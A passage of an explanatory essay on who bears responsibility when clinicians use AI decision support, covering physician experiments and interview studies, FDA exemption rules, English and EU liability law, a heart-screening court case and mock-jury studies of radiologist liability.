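The results don't support critics who want to share responsibility either. The equal-responsibility group did worst, but its difference from the control group could be due to chance. It was also ten points behind the full-responsibility group, but that difference only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and Liu and Wu made several such comparisons. The physicians who shared responsibility also seem to have been overconfident. Their accuracy was about 0.50, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was 0.38, so their average confidence must have been near either 0.88 or 0.12, and 0.88 is far more likely.

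The critics' proposal differs somewhat from equal sharing. Smith and colleagues would still hold a doctor fully answerable for failing to check, which is a different message from telling her that half the responsibility for her diagnosis belongs to someone else. If a hospital shares responsibility with a developer, the experiment is a reason not to describe the arrangement to doctors that way.

The dynamic group's success is hard to interpret because a message that appears at the moment of disagreement might make a physician look again even if it didn't mention responsibility. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group that saw an equally prominent reminder to check, without any mention of responsibility.

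In the secondary results, the equal and dynamic groups agreed with GPT-5.2 and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and did both more often than the other two groups. Yet the equal group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group with the highest. Their initial accuracy did not differ significantly, so physicians in the equal group probably made worse revisions. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made these physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anybody felt. They also do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so it is unclear whether the dynamic group did better by catching GPT-5.2's errors or by accepting its good advice.

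No patient could come to harm in the experiment, and no physician could face a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. The physicians were assigned "full responsibility" only through a statement on a screen, and they may already have known they had it.

### Doctors who already feel responsible

Most doctors in interview studies say they are responsible whether or not they use AI. The physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* thought they remained accountable even when they did not fully control how a system worked. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, saw responsibility as inseparable from the physician's role, although some admitted that AI advice could subtly influence their sense of responsibility. One worry raised in interviews for *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on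 precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* was that future doctors might feel less responsible for decisions made with AI.

If the physicians in the control group already thought this way, a rule of full responsibility would have changed little for them, while a rule of equal responsibility would have contradicted their beliefs. That would fit the results. The practical defence would then be better understood as an argument against weakening doctors' sense of responsibility than as a claim that strengthening it will make them more careful.

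But feeling responsible doesn't necessarily involve much checking. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital while they sorted statements about what an imaginary decision support system might do. Almost all of them wanted the physician to keep "final responsibility". Some thought it necessary for their professional autonomy or for knowing what was going on, but others simply wanted to stay in control, including one who said, "I always want to do what I want."

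Their idea of final responsibility was quite undemanding. They wanted to feel in charge, to know roughly what the system was advising, and to be able to overrule it. They did not need to understand how it had reached its recommendation. Many would have required physicians to give a reason for overruling the system. One physician favoured this rule as a way to prevent unsafe decisions, but it would make people more careful about rejecting advice than about accepting it.

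Van Cauwenberge and colleagues call this a very limited version of control. They contrast it with meaningful human control as the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it. On that definition, a system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and at least one person who designs or uses it has to understand its possible effects and their moral importance. Direct human supervision is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control.

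The physicians in Ghent had little experience with such systems, and they described what they wanted rather than what they did. But their answers show how a doctor could sincerely accept final responsibility and still only glance at a plausible recommendation. Sole accountability would make her more careful only if she thought it required her to look for errors.

### Disagreement in the consulting room

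*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations from the Shared CAIRE project, in which 21 British clinicians each saw three patients played by actors. The clinicians had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin or whether to advise a caesarean. A mock-up AI gave them scripted outputs, some of which conflicted with clinical guidance. Several members of the team had also written the paper that warned about liability sinks.

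All the clinicians said they would be liable if a patient was harmed. "You can't blame a tool for the decision you make," said one. But knowing this did not make it comfortable to disagree with the AI. In one scenario, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier operation was a well-established reason against it. A clinician who recognised the danger, and accepted that a wrong decision would be her fault, said the recommendation "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

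Lawton and colleagues worry about "algorithmic deference", in which clinicians follow advice that they think is inferior, perhaps to protect themselves from liability. If a clinician rejects the advice and the patient is harmed, a lawyer will ask her why. Fear of blame could therefore make clinicians less careful, which is the opposite of what defenders of sole accountability expect. The mock-jury studies address whether agreeing with the system really is safer in court, but clinicians may defer merely because they believe it is.

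The pressure to agree may sometimes help the patient. One diabetes clinician felt pushed towards starting insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. In that scenario, the AI's recommendation agreed with clinical guidance.

One finding supports the practical defence. In one version of the system, the AI talked to the patient beforehand and they agreed on a decision, which the clinician could simply sign off. Every clinician who had this version chose to see the patient instead. Someone who expects to answer for the result ought to behave this way, but an extra appointment is easy to arrange in a simulation and would be much harder to arrange in a full clinic.

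Outside clinicians who reviewed transcripts of the consultations agreed with the outcome 73 per cent of the time and rated only 10 per cent of the consultations below expectations. These figures include consultations with good AI advice, with bad AI advice and with no AI, so they don't show how many clinicians gave in to a bad recommendation. The reviewers were less inclined than the participants to single out the clinician. When asked who would be responsible if the patient were harmed, they named the clinician in 30 of 67 answers. Some of the other answers named the hospital trust or said an investigation would be needed.

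Lawton and colleagues also cite an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 54 per cent of 929 doctors said they would be confident ignoring a recommendation they disagreed with. The simulations suggest that some of them would find this harder than they expect. The clinicians generally preferred a version of the system that gave them information, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending a treatment. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use only systems of that kind until the law on defective products is reformed.

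### Checking, avoiding and not reporting

Fear of liability may also determine whether doctors use a system at all. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of a tool that recommended drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it. The paper's title, *It's still 100% on me*, comes from a physician who said that, as the prescriber, she would still carry all the liability.

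Much of what the physicians described was careful. All but one would first make their own decision, then check it against clinical guidelines, and look at the AI's recommendation last. Almost all would still consult a trusted colleague about a difficult case and record the advice, partly because the note could help defend them in court. These habits would catch some errors. But a doctor who checks to protect herself will look mainly for conflicts with the guidelines, and may pay less attention to whether the guidelines suit an unusual patient.

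The same concern made physicians wary of the tool. American medical record systems already show safety warnings for certain drugs, and a doctor's click on a warning is evidence that she read it. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count against them in the same way. Mansi and colleagues report that this uncertainty would lead physicians to avoid referring to the recommendations.

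Some doctors were reluctant to report the tool's errors through its feedback button, in case the report made them responsible for fixing the problem or became evidence in a lawsuit. One would email the medical director instead. Another would enter only text that was already in the patient's notes. So liability could make individual doctors more careful while depriving the developer of information that would protect other doctors' patients.

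These physicians were used to being liable for their prescriptions, so their reluctance came mostly from uncertainty about liability. A clear rule might reduce that reluctance even if it left them solely accountable. Mansi and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and asked about an imaginary tool, so their study can suggest how liability affects doctors' behaviour but not how often it does.

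### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would have to attach a real consequence to accountability. Researchers could not easily change the law for individual doctors, but hospitals could randomly assign departments to different rules for reviewing mistakes. In some departments, the clinician alone would have to explain an error to a panel of colleagues. In others, the hospital and the developer would also have to explain their parts in it. Clinicians in a third group would simply be reminded to check whenever they disagreed with the system.

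Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a milder version of this idea. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays on several occasions with results from a sham AI, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's results would be saved, since people may behave differently if someone could later see that they had overruled it. A larger trial could plant errors in the same way, including findings the system failed to flag.

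Overall accuracy alone would not show whether sole accountability makes clinicians more careful. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases out of 100. One group of clinicians gets 72 of those 80 right and corrects 4 of the system's 20 mistakes. Another gets only 64 of the 80 right but corrects 12 of the mistakes. Both groups are right 76 times, although the second corrects three times as many errors. If sole accountability made clinicians in the first group perform like those in the second, a trial that counted only correct diagnoses would show no effect.

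Researchers would therefore need to score cases with good advice separately from cases with bad advice. They should also record how long each case took, how often clinicians avoided the system, whether they reported its faults, and who they thought was responsible. The trial should run for months, because Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors may stop noticing the cues. Judging by the spread of scores in their experiment, researchers would need about 160 physicians in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy over ten cases. They would probably need more to detect a similar difference in errors caught, because each physician would see only a few errors.

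## Whom the law and juries hold accountable

A patient who sues over a missed bleed will usually claim negligence. Under both American and English law, he has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The radiologist clearly owed this patient a duty. He could probably show causation too, since he would not have received t-PA if she had reported the bleed. The dispute would be over whether she breached her duty.

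A radiologist breaches her duty of care if she falls below the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonable clinician would use in the circumstances. American states word the standard differently, but courts usually rely on other doctors to explain what a competent colleague would have done. A missed bleed doesn't prove negligence by itself, because competent radiologists miss some. A doctor can also be negligent without deserving much blame. An exhausted trainee who does her best may still miss a bleed that a reasonable radiologist would have seen.

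This standard can discourage doctors from following unusual advice. Suppose doctors normally give 10 milligrams of a drug, and a system recommends 30 for one patient. If his doctor gives 10 and he gets worse, she can call experts to testify that they would have done the same. If she gives 30 and the dose harms him, she has to defend a departure from normal practice. As long as few doctors rely on such systems, she is safest in court if she follows the advice only when it matches what she would have done anyway, which does little for the patient. If most doctors came to follow the system, a doctor who ignored it would be departing from normal practice.

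The standard of care does not prevent a court from also holding the hospital or the developer liable. But Mezrich, a doctor quoted by Health Imaging, thinks the lack of settled law on autonomous AI creates a bias towards treating it as a tool and holding the radiologist primarily responsible. He expects much the same result if AI acts as the radiologist's assistant, because the radiologist would be supervising it. He would expect the facility to be responsible only when an algorithm works autonomously. If he is right, the law favours the tool view partly because legislators have not provided an alternative, and that is no reason to think the result is fair.

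### The heart screening case in Alabama

Bettelheim writes that a developer avoided liability because a licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licence played a smaller role in the Alabama Supreme Court's judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, of 26 May 2023.

Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic and used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's report listed the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him,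 in effect, that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition.

HeartWise argued in its defence that its software was a tool, like an X-ray or a blood pressure monitor, and that doctors used their own judgement to interpret the results. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." The court agreed that doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists. But it said that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate rules in its software. It also accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient.

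Sampson's widow lost her negligence claim against HeartWise largely because neither her complaint nor her experts alleged that the company had entered her husband's data wrongly, used inaccurate rules or designed the programme carelessly. The complaint instead accused the company of failing to diagnose him. One of her experts, a cardiologist, testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a 29-year-old, but he said expressly that he was not criticising HeartWise. The court added that a state statute governs errors in medical care, and both sides agreed that it didn't cover the company.

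The licence mattered because it showed which tasks HeartWise had taken on. The case is poor authority for claiming that such a clause protects a developer whose software is wrong. The court did not have to decide whether HeartWise should have warned the clinic against screening people so young, though that is a fair question.

The court revived a claim that HeartWise had committed fraud through the advertising on its website, because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on that advertising. A brochure at the clinic promised that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis." A company that sells its product to patients in those terms has a weak argument when it tells a court that the product never diagnoses anything. The court also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors, without deciding whether anyone had been careless.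 It did so only because the clinic and doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss that claim.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who studies malpractice litigation, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects companies that develop AI tools will be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability."

### When American law requires reviewable advice

American device law deals directly with the clinician's ability to evaluate advice. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, in what the FDA identifies as section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. The first rules out software that analyses medical images or signals. The others, in the wording given by the law firm Haynes Boone in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, come to this:

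- The software displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a healthcare professional or gives her recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

The last condition makes the critics' objection a legal test. Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the two resulting categories "device" and "non-device" decision support. This arrangement is sensible because the law relies more on the doctor when she can examine the reasons for a recommendation, and a regulator examines the product when she can't.

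But the condition concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review anything. In the Pakistani trial, doctors could compare ChatGPT's faulty recommendations with the written cases, and many still made mistakes. A doctor with 40 patients to see may not have time to read the software's reasons, even when it displays all of them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. Neither version is binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

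The FDA's 2026 guidance makes it easier for software to give a single recommendation and stay exempt, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The reasons behind a recommendation matter more when it is the only one, because the doctor has no list of options as a reminder that there are alternatives. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that the FDA recommends developers disclose the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. Knowing the inputs would help a clinician avoid counting a sign that the software has already counted.

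The FDA also recognises that a clinician needs time to review a recommendation. Its position is that software for time-critical decisions may not allow independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), although it has not defined "time-critical". It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A program that warned a nurse about sepsis would therefore have trouble qualifying, however clearly it showed the basis for its warning.

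The FDA regulates the radiologist's software because it analyses an image, which excludes it from an exemption meant for advice that clinicians can review. A malpractice court would still judge her by the standard of care, and may hold her liable for misjudging the software's output. These positions can be consistent if experts testify about what a reasonable radiologist could have done with the flag and outline that the software gave her. Together they would be unfair only if the court assumed that she could see more than that.

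### English law and the tool

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI. The fullest guide to how they might decide them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how existing law applies to new technology. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the statement was published on 7 July 2026, and the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges. Judges don't have to follow the statement, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *FutureProof* (2026).

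The Taskforce begins from something like the tool view. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026), its draft said that AI would in many cases be "a tool" of the people who control it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* repeats the statement's example of a radiologist, who owes her patient the same duty of care whether she uses AI or reads the scan with the naked eye. The AI can't be liable because it is not a legal person.

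The usual test of negligence also still applies. Under the *Bolam* rule, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, provided that the opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine and describes several ways a clinician might be negligent. She might fail to oversee an AI system's output properly, use a system she doesn't understand well enough, or even fail to use one at all. For example, if software is good at finding tumours, a radiologist may need a logical reason for not using it.

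Requiring a clinician to understand the system could be unfair to her. Critics of the tool view say that a clinician who can't understand an opaque system has an excuse, whereas a lawyer could use her lack of understanding as evidence of carelessness. The two positions are compatible if "sufficient" understanding means knowing what the system is for, how often it errs and which patients it does not suit. She can learn those things if somebody tells her. A court that expected her to understand the calculation would be requiring something that even the developer may not be able to do.

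The statement's position on developers is very close to Smith and colleagues' argument. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a developer may owe the patient a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors in its software's output were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. So a developer can be liable for a fault because the radiologist could not find it. The statement cites a Canadian case about a medical product, *Hollis v Dow Corning*, as an example of liability split between a doctor and a supplier. A claim may still fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the software would go wrong.

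Hospitals are less able than developers to deny responsibility. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning it can give the work to somebody else but remains answerable if that person is careless. According to Mandagere, a trust that uses a diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. It can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards. The German patients wanted roughly this arrangement, in which a nearby institution pays them before disputing who was responsible.

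The main possibilities in English law look something like this:

| What happened | Clinician | NHS trust | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She carelessly accepted a wrong output | Negligent | Liable for her negligence as her employer | Perhaps liable too, if it should have known that clinicians would miss such errors |
| She relied on it reasonably, but the developer had been careless | Probably not negligent | Unlikely to escape by blaming the developer | Perhaps negligent |
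| She relied on it reasonably, and nobody had been careless | Not negligent | Probably not liable | Liable only if the software counts as a product and was defective |

The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, is more pessimistic. In June 2026 it warned that current law allows courts to hold doctors fully liable for harm from AI errors and asked for changes to product law, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا* (2026). One of its examples was a system that wrongly recommends more warfarin, a blood thinner, causing a severe bleed. Whether the doctor was negligent should depend on what she could see. If the patient's latest blood test showed his blood was already too thin, she should have caught the mistake. If the system had used another patient's result and displayed it under this patient's name, a responsible body of doctors might well have prescribed the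 same dose. The health department says that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

Proving what caused an injury may be harder than proving carelessness. A patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care, and Clyde & Co note that it may be difficult to reproduce what the AI would have said if the doctor had used it properly. But if a developer should have kept a record of the inputs and did not, the judge may view the patient's evidence generously and the developer's critically. The same applies to a professional who should have written down why she trusted an output and did not. Clyde & Co advise clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer. These notes would also help patients who want an explanation but do not plan to sue.

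### When software counts as a product

In the last row of the table, the injured patient has nobody to claim from unless product law applies. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products without proving that anyone was careless, but its drafters had physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co thinks AI built into radiology equipment might be covered, but a chatbot probably would not be. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* adds that the position of standalone software isn't entirely settled.

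The law may therefore treat patients differently depending on how a hospital obtained its software. Suppose two hospitals use the same defective code to look for bleeds, but one bought it inside a CT scanner and the other downloaded it. A patient at the first hospital may be able to claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, while a patient at the second probably can't. No moral difference between the two cases could justify this.

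The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose" in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). On its *Product liability* page, the Commission provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them. It also proposes that, in some cases where the evidence is exceptionally difficult, courts should presume a defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to report late in 2027, and Parliament would then have to act to change the law.

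The European Union has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), which covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so an injury from older software may still come under the old rules.

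An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if one seems likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defects in opaque software are expensive to prove, which is one reason a patient might sue the doctor instead and make her a liability sink. These rules address that problem. A manufacturer can't use a contract with the hospital to exclude its liability to the patient.

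National negligence law still applies to a careless doctor under the Directive. The manufacturer is liable for a wrong output only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. People aren't entitled to expect software to find every bleed, but a developer that promised to find nearly all of them would have more difficulty using that defence than one that had published its miss rate.

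### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm and doesn't decide who compensates a patient. For high-risk systems, which include much medical software, it requires the developer to make effective human oversight possible. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also help users stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

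The tool view assumes that the clinician can reject the advice, and these provisions make other people responsible for ensuring that she can. A hospital would be in breach if it put a trainee in charge of checking a system but gave her neither training nor permission to overrule it. Training and design may not be enough, however. In the mammogram experiment, the wrong suggestions misled most of the radiologists, although they were competent and free to disagree.

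The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, which is how diagnostic software usually qualifies. So for more than a year after the new liability rules begin, a patient may be able to claim for defective software that did not yet have to meet the Act's rules on oversight.

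### What mock jurors think of disagreement

Juries decide many of the American malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may not reason as lawyers do. Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025). According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, they had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each case had five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and what participants learned about its accuracy.

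When the AI had found the bleed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with about 56 per cent when the radiologist had used no AI and about half when the AI had missed the bleed too. The cancer case followed the same pattern, with 78.7 per cent siding with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by the radiology software company AZmed, also gives the 72.9 per cent figure.

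In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. According to the podcast Code & Cure, a physician gains little protection when the AI also misses the abnormality. Bettelheim brought the work to a wider audience in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026).

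If the software helps radiologists find enough bleeds, avoiding it because of these results would be a mistake. Readers in Stockholm missed 24 bleeds without AI. If all 24 patients sued and won as often as patients did in the experiment, they would win about 13 cases. The best product flagged 17 of those bleeds. If the readers had used it and dismissed all 17 flags, the patients would win about 16 cases. But if the flags had led them to find just four of the 17, the patients would win slightly fewer cases than without AI, because there would be fewer mistakes, even though each would be harder to defend. The calculation leaves out patients harmed when a radiologist accepts a false alarm.

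The experiment also didn't test how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false flag, so that a stroke patient went without t-PA. They might excuse her for being cautious or blame her for trusting a machine. So although the results show that rejecting correct advice is risky in court, they don't show that a radiologist would be safe accepting all advice.

Jurors are partly justified in being harder on a radiologist who had a correct AI flag. She had a warning that a colleague without AI did not have, so the harm was easier to foresee. But jurors judge her already knowing that the flag was correct. She didn't know that when she saw it, and they may find it hard to imagine her doubt.

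### Error rates and a second look

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. The relevant error rates are the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of flags that are false alarms, and the false omission rate, which is the proportion of unflagged scans that contain an abnormality.

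A high false discovery rate helps explain why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag. In Stockholm, when the reader thought a scan was clear, most of the best product's flags and nearly all of the weakest product's were false alarms. A juror who didn't know that might assume that a flag was close to proof. A low false omission rate can also help the radiologist, because a bleed the radiologist missed was probably hard to see if software that rarely misses bleeds missed it too.

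Lawyers could still mislead a jury by citing a product's overall false discovery rate, even if the figure is accurate. Many of the product's correct flags are on bleeds that the radiologist also sees, so the overall rate can be much lower than the rate on scans she thinks are clear, which is the one that matters when she disagrees with a flag. The figures also help her more if she knew them at the time. If she first heard the false alarm rate from her lawyer, it can still correct the jurors' idea of what a flag means, but it can't have been her reason for dismissing one.

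Bernstein and his team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects whom people side with. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the experiment, in which 282 participants considered the case of the missed bleed and the patient who received t-PA. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with its result. She missed the bleed in both versions. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient in the first version and just over half in the second. With groups of about 140, the true difference could be around 11 percentage points larger or smaller, but is unlikely to be zero.

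The participants seem to have treated the second radiologist's extra reading as evidence of care, though someone might have thought her worse than the first because she missed the bleed twice, once after a warning. Their view is reasonable if she did look again, but a hospital could record two readings for every scan while giving radiologists time for only one. A fair jury would want to know how long she spent on the second reading and whether she examined the spot the software had marked.

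Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so later jurors may judge differently. These percentages also do not predict how often patients would win real trials. The participants read a short account and did not hear from expert witnesses or have to persuade other jurors. Many malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, but jurors' attitudes can still affect those cases because lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do.

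### An expectation that no doctor could meet

In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue that hospitals are adopting AI faster than legislators are making rules for it, and that the blame for its mistakes is shifting to physicians. They describe the physician's position as a "superhuman dilemma" in which she has to know when to trust the system and when to override it, and may take the blame for getting either wrong. They think this could add to burnout and even cause more errors, and they want hospitals to help physicians learn when to rely on AI.

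The mock-jury results support part of this, since people blamed a radiologist more for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. But under negligence law in both countries, a clinician who weighs the advice as a reasonable colleague would has met the standard of care, even if she gets the answer wrong. The expectation that she be superhuman comes from judging her decision by its result. A hospital could make that harder by recording how often the software turned out to be right on scans its radiologists had thought were clear, and regularly giving them the figure. A jury could then see what a radiologist knew when she dismissed the flag.
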